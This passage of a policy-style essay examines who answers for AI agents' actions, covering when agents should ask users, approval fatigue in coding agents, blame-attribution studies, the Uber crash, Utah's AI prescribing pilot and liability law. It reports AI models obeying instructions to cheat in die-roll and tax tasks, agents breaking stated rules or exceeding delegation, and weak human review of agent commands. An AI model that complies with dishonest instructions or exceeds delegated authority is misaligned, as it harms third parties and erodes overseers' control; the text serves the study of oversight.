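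Models have since become much stronger, but they still have difficulty noticing what a user has left out. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on browser tasks, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Another model played users who made each request in their own words. On average, the agents met 69% of the requirements when given the original instructions and 44% when given the users' versions. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Neither giving GPT-6 Astra a profile of the user nor making it ask a question recovered the loss. In about 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on a requirement the user had mentioned but got it wrong.

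Finally, the system has to obey the rules it is given. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test with incomplete instructions, estimates that when the goal had been unclear, giving agents the information they asked for would raise task completion by about 15 percentage points but do little to reduce violations of constraints. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing agents showed a similar weakness, since they usually mentioned the rule they were breaking. A timer in the heater would still enforce a ten-minute limit, but it could not check that a responsible adult was watching.

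### Owned mistakes and unowned successes

A decision can have a clear owner and still be a bad one. Suppose the maker has declared that the heater must not run unattended, and the agent explains this to the parent. The parent understands, approves anyway and goes downstairs. Everyone knows who approved the action, but the child is still alone with a dangerous heater.

A decision that nobody owns can also be good. Suppose instead that the parent turns the heater on by hand and is then called away. The agent detects that the child is alone and turns the heater off, although nobody has approved a rule for this. On Wi's account, the agent had no authority to act. The parent could have approved such a rule in advance, but people can't anticipate every situation in which they would want help.

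One good result does not show that the agent should have a general power to turn things off. The same agent might switch off a humidifier that a sick child needs. Whether it should have that power depends on how often its guesses are right and how much harm the wrong ones do, and the knowledge view is better for assessing both.

OpenAI takes a more permissive approach than Wi. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says it expects its models to fill in missing details when they act as agents, while carefully controlling side effects. This risks what *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) calls a boundary violation, in which an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one example, an Asian student asked the image tool Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, changes she had not approved.

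### When an agent should ask

An agent that is unsure can guess or ask. Let p be the probability that its guess is wrong, H the harm a wrong guess would do, and c the cost of interrupting someone. If the person always answers correctly, the agent should ask when

p × H > c

If an agent is right 99.99% of the time, p is 0.0001. If interrupting the parent costs 50 cents in time and annoyance, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than $5,000. It should ask about a heater that might cause a $300,000 fire, but not about a lamp.

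Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a more general version of this rule in *Value of Information*. Their agent estimates how much each possible answer would improve its decision, and asks only if the average improvement is worth more than the user's effort in answering. They compared it with agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Their method matched or beat the best threshold in 18 of 20 conditions, without being tuned for each task.

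People also give wrong answers. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember users' preferences, counts the chance of a wrong answer as part of the cost of asking. If e is that chance, guessing costs p × H on average and asking costs c + e × H. The agent should then ask when

(p − e) × H > c

This can make the two views conflict. Suppose the parent answers questions about the heater wrongly one time in 100. If the agent followed those answers, each error would have an owner, but the agent would make about 10,000 errors in a million actions instead of 100.

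Wi proposes getting each answer from the person in a position to know it, which reduces the conflict. The parent is a poor source of facts about the heater but is unlikely to be wrong about whether they want it on tonight. The agent may also need the parent's permission even if it could predict the answer perfectly. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* draws a similar line between gaps an agent can fill by research and questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle.

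OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) distinguishes misunderstanding what the user wants from making a mistake while carrying it out, such as giving an incorrect dose of medication. Asking the user a question can help with the misunderstanding, but it would not correct the dose.

If the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards, H is small and the agent has less reason to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes this into account. On simulated household tasks where it could not rely on later corrections, the agent satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as they reasoned more.

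An agent can also search for the answer before asking anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows how the value of searching falls after each failure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the heater's manual is online, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the manual is less likely to be online, so the second search has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. At some point it is better to ask the parent to find the paper copy.

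The downside of asking also depends on what else the person has to do. When several agents share one person, a question from one delays the answers to the others, so Wang and colleagues conclude that no agent can determine the best time to ask from its own task alone. They designed a rule that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In their simulations, it reduced total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three simpler rules, though they assumed every answer was correct.

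Models do not currently seem to follow a common rule about when to ask a person. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 runs each of three models on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A deployer who replaced one model with another could greatly change how many decisions reach a person without changing the written policy.

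### Choosing between the two views

The knowledge view gives better guidance when an action is common and its mistakes are minor, visible and easy to undo. A home agent that adjusts the lights will soon produce enough evidence to show whether people like its choices, and naming an owner for each choice would be tiresome. The knowledge view is also more useful in situations nobody foresaw, where there is no declaration to follow.

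The ownership view gives better guidance when mistakes are rare but severe, because people may not know the error rate well enough to rely on it. A tester would need about 30,000 independent trials without an error to be 95% confident that an agent makes no more than one error in 10,000 actions. For a heater that runs once a night, that would take 82 years. A maker could test 30,000 heaters in one night instead, but would learn less about an unusual home. A declared limit on running time does not depend on an estimate of the error rate.

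Ownership also matters more when the decision depends on someone's wishes or puts other people at risk. Accuracy alone does not entitle an agent to spend the parent's money, and if the heater starts a fire, the neighbour needs someone to question.

A deployer can combine the two by estimating the expected loss for each kind of action before granting execution authority and then naming an owner for the kinds it allows. The owner should receive error reports and have the power to withdraw the agent's permission. Otherwise the owner would have to answer for mistakes without being able to stop them.

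## What people do when a machine executes and they approve

Naming someone as responsible for a decision achieves little if that person doesn't think about it. Researchers have begun to measure how much thought people give to decisions that a machine carries out, and whom others blame when those decisions go wrong.

### Cheating through a machine

Behavioural scientists often study dishonesty with a die-roll task, in which participants see a roll, report the number and earn more for reporting a higher one. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used ten rolls and paid one US cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

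The first experiment had 597 American participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Example data | Chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
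| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment had 801 participants, about 600 of whom could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, and their results were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less dishonest. People can turn a dial towards profit without spelling out the lie, as they would have to if they wrote a rule to report a six after rolling a one. The scoring may exaggerate the difference in cheating between the two methods. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. The pattern also appeared in the numbers reported, so counting small turns of the dial as cheating doesn't fully explain it. But some participants may have set the dial without much thought.

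Vague instructions do not necessarily create a responsibility gap. When the researchers asked a separate group what the program would do after learning from each set of data, the most common answer was correct. A participant who chose the data with only sixes could therefore foresee the result and is responsible for it, though their intent would be harder to prove than if they had written a rule.

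The results give some support to Wi's proposal that people should state exactly what they authorise. But even participants who wrote explicit rules cheated more than those who reported the rolls themselves, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

### An agent that doesn't refuse

In a third experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked AI models for it more often than they asked humans.

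Human agents were much less likely than AI agents to obey instructions to cheat. When told to cheat on every roll, only about 40% of the human agents obeyed, even though refusing lost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of the time. A fourth experiment taxed earnings and gave the tax to the Red Cross. About 25% of the human agents obeyed instructions to declare no income, compared with about 60% of the AI agents.

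A human agent who is told to do something dishonest can refuse, and shares the blame if they obey. When an AI model takes the agent's place, the person giving the instruction may be the only human who considers whether to cheat.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions forbidding the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. A general reminder about honesty had much less effect on the three more recent models. A company that relied on such specific prohibitions would have to write one for every task, and the purchasing agents that Okamoto and colleagues tested in 2026 sometimes broke a rule in their instructions anyway.

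Köbis and colleagues also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, but the answers showed no clear pattern. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars that addresses the question more directly. Respondents said they accepted responsibility when using such a car, but the more they trusted it, the less likely they were to stay aware of their surroundings. Their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. The study measured intentions rather than driving, but it suggests that people can sincerely accept responsibility for a machine without being ready to intervene.

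### How often users approve

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not show that users are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that they should have rejected. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

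Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with files they need. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

Many users also avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

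Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval. One reason may be that users know best what they want and can judge a plan against it, whereas a single command may be hard to understand and looks much like the many before it. They may also have rejected many plans as inefficient rather than dangerous.

People can approve fewer steps without paying less attention. An earlier study by Anthropic found that interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that experienced users were also more likely to let the agent approve its own actions. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble.

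### Why checking feels pointless

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study of human oversight, argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. A short calculation shows how little a reviewer of a reliable agent gets for their effort. Let e be the share of the agent's requests that are wrong, and d the share of those that the reviewer catches. The average number of reviews for each error found is

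N = 1 / (e × d)

The last column of the table uses the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment.

| Wrong requests | Reviews per error found, if the reviewer catches all | Reviews per error found, if the reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 147 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 735 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | About 73,500 |

Someone who reviewed 100 requests a day from the most reliable of these agents, and never missed an error, would find one every 100 working days. At the lower catch rate, finding one would take nearly three years. In the meantime, reading less carefully would save time and seem to do no harm. The catch rate would then probably fall further, as it did during the testers' sessions.

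It may not be a mistake to stop checking. Suppose each review takes a developer ten seconds, at $60 an hour. Finding one error in the bottom row would cost about $1,700 with the perfect reviewer and $12,000 with the other reviewer. This is worth paying if the agent might delete a company's customer records, but not if it might misname a file.

A reliable agent is still preferable to an unreliable one. In 10,000 requests, an agent with an error rate of one in 100 makes about 100 mistakes, and its reviewer would have to catch 99 of them to match the reliable agent with no reviewer. But an organisation can't count on a reviewer to catch the few errors a reliable agent makes, and an approval doesn't show that the reviewer considered the risk.

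### The fly that stood in for the others

Even an attentive reviewer may lack the information to spot a mistake. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results across the group. Its final numbers fell within the permitted range, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded.

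A check of the agent's method showed that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but with a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong result. A scientist who approved the agent's output without checking the method would have endorsed one she would never have accepted.

The records that could reveal such a mistake are often too long to read. Passi and Singh describe five agents that worked together to find which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

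Passi and Singh argue that users can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. Agent developers tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, because these are easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh's fieldwork does not show how often mistakes like the fly occur. But the people in this laboratory were looking for faults and still accepted the result at first, so an ordinary user would probably have done no better.

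### Setting the terms beforehand

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Reviewing every reply would take up the time the agent was meant to save, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she may notice too late that the agent has revealed a colleague's unpublished results.

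Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing the agent do more of the work beforehand, by writing an agenda that sets out the agent's limits, the values it should respect and the situations in which it must come back to her. Afterwards she would inspect its records and revise the agenda. The proposal builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automation, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Baum and colleagues put less weight on monitoring because people find it hard to keep up. If the agent still causes harm, she is strictly answerable in Kiener's sense, because she had a chance to take precautions.

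Users' willingness to reject plans gives this proposal some support, since it asks people to judge what they seem to examine more carefully. But the agenda can cover only what its author thinks of. A biologist probably wouldn't write a rule against letting one fly represent all the others, because no colleague would need to be told. Spelling out every step of the method would prevent the mistake but leave her with much of the work.

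Baum and colleagues distinguish people who perform an oversight role from people who are only assigned it. The research leader performs the role if she reads the records and changes the agenda when something goes wrong. She holds it in name only if she signs an agenda that someone else wrote and never looks at it again.

### Whom observers blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with participants from the UK and the US. The first had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. Participants read a story in which someone hacks bank accounts, then rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The table shows average ratings from the second and third experiments.

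| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided by itself to get money by hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked the human to make money, and the human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

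When one party asked only for money and the other chose an illegal way to get it, participants mostly blamed the one that chose the method. But they judged humans more severely than AI systems for the same choice, giving an average rating of 94 to a human who decided to hack and 74 to an AI system that did so.

Taken together with the die-roll results, this is worrying because vague instructions seem to make people more willing to cheat through a machine and may also reduce the blame they get for it. The comparison isn't exact, since the user in the story had no bad intentions and someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" may know what will follow, but an outside observer often can't tell the two apart.

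Blame also depended on how the story described the machine. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI system into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the system had chosen to hack, average blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 in the earlier version, even though the user had done the same thing. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so participants could have blamed everyone fully. Adding a developer who had failed to test the system also reduced the ratings for the user, but hardly changed those for the AI. A detailed description of a system may therefore lead people to blame someone less, even when it adds no facts about what that person did.

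Earlier studies of automated driving disagreed about whether people blame the machine more. Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when a human driver and an automated driver both made mistakes, people blamed the automated one less. Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. Which driver people blame more seems to depend on which drivers they compare and what each one did.

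### Where the machine's share goes

A court cannot make an AI system pay, so jurors who blame one have to move its share of the fault to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four cases, dividing 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

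In the first round, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI system. Jurors who thought AI systems could plan or feel were not much more likely to do so. Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript gave identical answers at first, but then reassigned the system's 15% of the fault in different ways.

| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
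| First juror, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the system's whole share to the deployer. The second kept the other three parties' shares in roughly the same proportions. The third increased the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the deployer's. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of fault from the award, the third juror's change would cost the victim $15,000.

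Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. If the deployer should take on all of the system's fault, some of it leaked to the victim or the user in 73% of the judgements that had blamed the system. If each party's share should grow in proportion, the figure is 27%. The lower figure is better evidence of a problem, since the higher one includes jurors who only rescaled the shares, as the second juror did. However, the study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI system as an option both times, so some jurors may have just changed their minds.

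### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person takes the blame for a system's failure. This person is usually the nearest operator and had little control over what the system did. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology and the company behind it. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents may end up in this position.

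In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

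Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had a steering wheel and a brake. The board concluded that if she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she was at fault. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, watching a machine that rarely needs help, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching. She alone received a criminal penalty, although the company's decisions had made her failure more likely and its consequences worse.

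The same reasoning applies to the software user who approves a dangerous command after fifty harmless ones. The user could have read the command, so the control condition is met in a sense. But a company that knows how rarely people catch such commands can foresee the failure better than the user can. If it still relies on approval as its main safeguard, it shares the fault for the dangerous commands that users approve.

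### Withdrawing approval in stages

A pilot in Utah is designed to reduce human approval on a schedule. In October 2026 the state began to let an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026) reported in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the one-year pilot covers only treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026) described three stages of physician review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician can reasonably answer for different things at each stage.

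| Stage | What the physician does | What the physician can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the AI system issues it | Whether each prescription was suitable, given the information available |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews the decisions afterwards | Whether the review found mistakes and led to a prompt warning |
| Later patients | Checks a weekly sample | Whether the checks were careful and led to action on any pattern of mistakes |

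In the first stage, the physician has control and a fair chance to foresee harm, so she is responsible for each decision much as if she had written the prescription herself. In the second stage, she can no longer prevent a patient from starting an unsuitable treatment. Suppose the system prescribes a retinoid cream, which doctors generally advise against in pregnancy, to a pregnant patient. If the physician reads the record the next day and does nothing, she is to blame for the delay but not for the prescription.

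In the third stage, most patients may never have a physician look at their case. Vallor and Vierkant described this situation, in which a professional samples a machine's diagnoses and has no connection with the person who is harmed. A physician who agreed to join the scheme accepted a duty to check the sample properly, but that agreement does not make her to blame for a prescription outside that sample. A patient harmed by such a prescription would have to turn to the company that built and runs the system, or to the officials who allowed it to prescribe without individual approval.

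The early stages could justify this if they showed that the system rarely makes mistakes, but 100 patients can't show much. Suppose 2% of its prescriptions are unsuitable and physicians catch 80% of those. They would still have about a one-in-five chance of finding nothing wrong in the first 100. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance would be about three in four. Physicians reading medical records are probably much more careful than those testers, but their catch rate is also likely to fall if they see one suitable prescription after another.

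The last stage has the opposite problem. If the system treated 200 patients a week with the same error rate, about four of them would get an unsuitable prescription. If the physician checked 20 of the 200, the sample would include one such patient every two or three weeks on average. Those checks would eventually reveal a recurring fault, but they wouldn't protect most of the patients it affects.

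Removing physicians' approval of prescriptions may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes are minor and patients can stop using the cream. The case would be weaker for drugs that can do lasting harm before anyone looks at the record. In either case, the organisers could test whether the reviews work by adding a few fictitious patients whose prescriptions contain known mistakes, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. They would then have evidence about the physicians as well as the machine before removing the next layer of approval.

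## How law and official policy assign responsibility

A neighbour whose flat has burnt down, or a patient harmed by one of the prescriptions that Utah's physicians never check, will probably ask a court for money before asking whether anyone was to blame. Courts and legislatures have several ways of deciding who owes the money, and some governments also require organisations to name in advance who will answer for an AI system.

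### The company that runs the system

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back at full price and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

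Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the airline's website.

The decision doesn't establish that a company always pays for its chatbot's mistakes. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which applies only if the company failed to take reasonable care. Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to do so, but the airline had told him nothing about how it built or tested the chatbot. A company that could prove careful testing might have a better defence. Hedley (2024), writing to other legal academics in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the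 problem superficially.

Moffatt would have had an easier claim if an employee had made the mistake. An employer generally has to pay when an employee is careless at work, even if it trained them well. It is unclear whether a chatbot can be careless in the same sense. If it can't, the customer has to show that the company itself was careless, so replacing staff with software makes some claims harder to win.

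The supplier of an AI system may also be held responsible for what the system does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US federal court in 2024 allowed the plaintiff to proceed with a claim that a vendor of AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out Air Canada's argument in that state. No one who developed, modified or used an AI system may defend a civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

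The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill, explains that the victim still has to prove negligence or a defect. The industry group TechNet therefore seems wrong to object that the bill risked creating strict liability. The analysis gives the example of a company that releases navigation software without testing how it handles construction zones. A car using the software speeds up at a road closure and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can win by showing that the testing was inadequate, and the company can't argue in its defense that the software decided to accelerate. If the testing had been adequate and the product wasn't defective, the pedestrian would lose.

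A more serious weakness is that the enacted law expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, even though, according to the analysis, the bill was meant to rule out the argument that an AI system acted unforeseeably. A defendant who can't argue that the agent acted by itself can therefore still argue that nobody could have known it would do so, which is close to Matthias's argument about learning machines.

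How far this helps a defendant depends on what had to be foreseeable. Blycha and colleagues point out that negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. In one case they cite, *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords ruled in his favour because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

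Blycha and colleagues add that so many agents have now exceeded their instructions that any deployer should expect it. This argument is convincing for unauthorised deletions or purchases, but less so for harms that nobody associates with the agent's task.

The California law also lets defendants argue that other people were at fault. It doesn't specify who bears the machine's share of the blame, so it does nothing to prevent blame leakage.

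### Liability without fault

A victim who can't prove carelessness may have a better chance of compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. A 1985 directive already did this for ordinary goods. The new directive expressly includes software, and a recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* extends this to software that runs in the cloud. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

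Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products first placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier products. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May from 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither directive.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Directives bind governments, not private companies, so an Austrian victim can't rely on this one directly against a manufacturer.

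A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its instructions and labelling, how people can be expected to use it, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. All of these count against the heater's maker. It designed the heater to accept commands from AI agents, so it could expect them to run it, yet it put the warning where no agent could read it.

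Wi's scheme might encourage companies to shift responsibility to users by declaring very narrow limits. The reference to expected use also makes this harder, because a company can foresee that people will run a bedroom heater all evening regardless of the label. The company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person either.

The agent's developer is also a manufacturer, and an agent that runs heaters without information about their limits may itself be defective. If both products were defective, the neighbour could claim the full loss from either company. The parent's forgetfulness would not reduce that claim, since the directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less because of a third party's mistake. But if the parent claimed for the family's own furniture, a court could reduce the award because of the parent's fault.

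The neighbour would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult without access to the agent's records. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the neighbour only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume that the defect or link exists unless the company disproves it.

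The directive leaves many losses uncovered. It applies to death, injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data, but not to other financial losses. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Moffatt, whose loss was only financial, would have got nothing under the directive, even though it doesn't require fault. A dentist couldn't claim for damage to equipment used only for work. Free open-source software developed outside any business is exempt. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, so a claim over an old heater may come too late.

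The directive also allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The developers of the care-home robot that hurt Tom might try to use it, since nobody knew about the lawnmower's effect. A court could answer that the defect was the robot's ability to pull hard enough to injure someone, which any engineer could have found. If the defence succeeded, Tom would have no one to blame and no compensation under the directive. Member states may remove the defence for some products.

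For losses outside the directive, victims in the EU mostly depend on national rules that require fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, partly by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The proposal would have helped people who could show carelessness but couldn't trace its effects through a complicated system, though not people harmed by a system whose makers and users had all been careful.

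Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to revive plans for AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted new rules, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets duties backed by fines, and fines imposed under its new enforcement powers go into the EU budget rather than to the people harmed.

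### People named in advance

The AI Act requires some organisations to decide who will supervise "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose between job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* currently requires developers to build these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. A stop button must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Wi's heater could not do this if nobody was allowed to switch it off above 45°C. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

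Neither duty applies yet. An amending law that the European Union adopted in 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or are safety components of, certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

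Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

Naming a supervisor doesn't make the supervision effective. Anthropic's testers had the authority to reject dangerous commands, but 86% of them didn't. Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, but a person who is aware of it can still give in to it. The two articles also leave open whether a supervisor who misses something deserves blame or owes anyone money.

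A code of practice under the Act sets separate rules for the companies that build the largest models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these companies must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance. The people with these jobs must also get the information they need. That requirement addresses a weakness that the July 2026 incident exposed at OpenAI, whose leaders did not know the significance of what another team had seen.

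The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company such as its manufacturer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drove itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request. Under an older law, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then recover the money from whoever was liable. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate accidents to learn from them, without deciding who was to blame. Ministers planned to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

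This should keep ordinary users out of the moral crumple zone. It would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because an authorised car has to drive safely without anyone monitoring it, and hers was a prototype that needed her to watch the road.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, first published in January 2026, is voluntary. It asks organisations to divide responsibility clearly among their own staff and their suppliers, to decide which actions need a person's approval, and to check that the approvals still work. The last request is unusual, and it is useful because people can quickly start approving actions out of habit.

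Australian defence policy is stricter about who is accountable, requiring an identifiable Accountable Officer and ruling out the transfer of accountability to a technology. In 2019, the countries that discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations adopted a similar principle, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This principle is not legally binding and does not identify which human should be accountable, so a government could accept it and still leave the programmer, the commander and the minister to blame one another. The group of experts that continued the talks was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

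An Accountable Officer has to explain what happened and can lose the post. But accepting the role does not by itself put anyone at fault, as Kiener argued about commanders.

Blycha and colleagues think appointing people is too slow for agents that work across many organisations. They argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They call this the legal attribution gap and propose a register linking every agent to a person or company, with software that checks legal limits before each action. Their proposal would help most when agents from several companies deal with one another. It would add little in the heater case, where everyone knows who the parties are and the dispute is about what each should have done.

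### The European inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic
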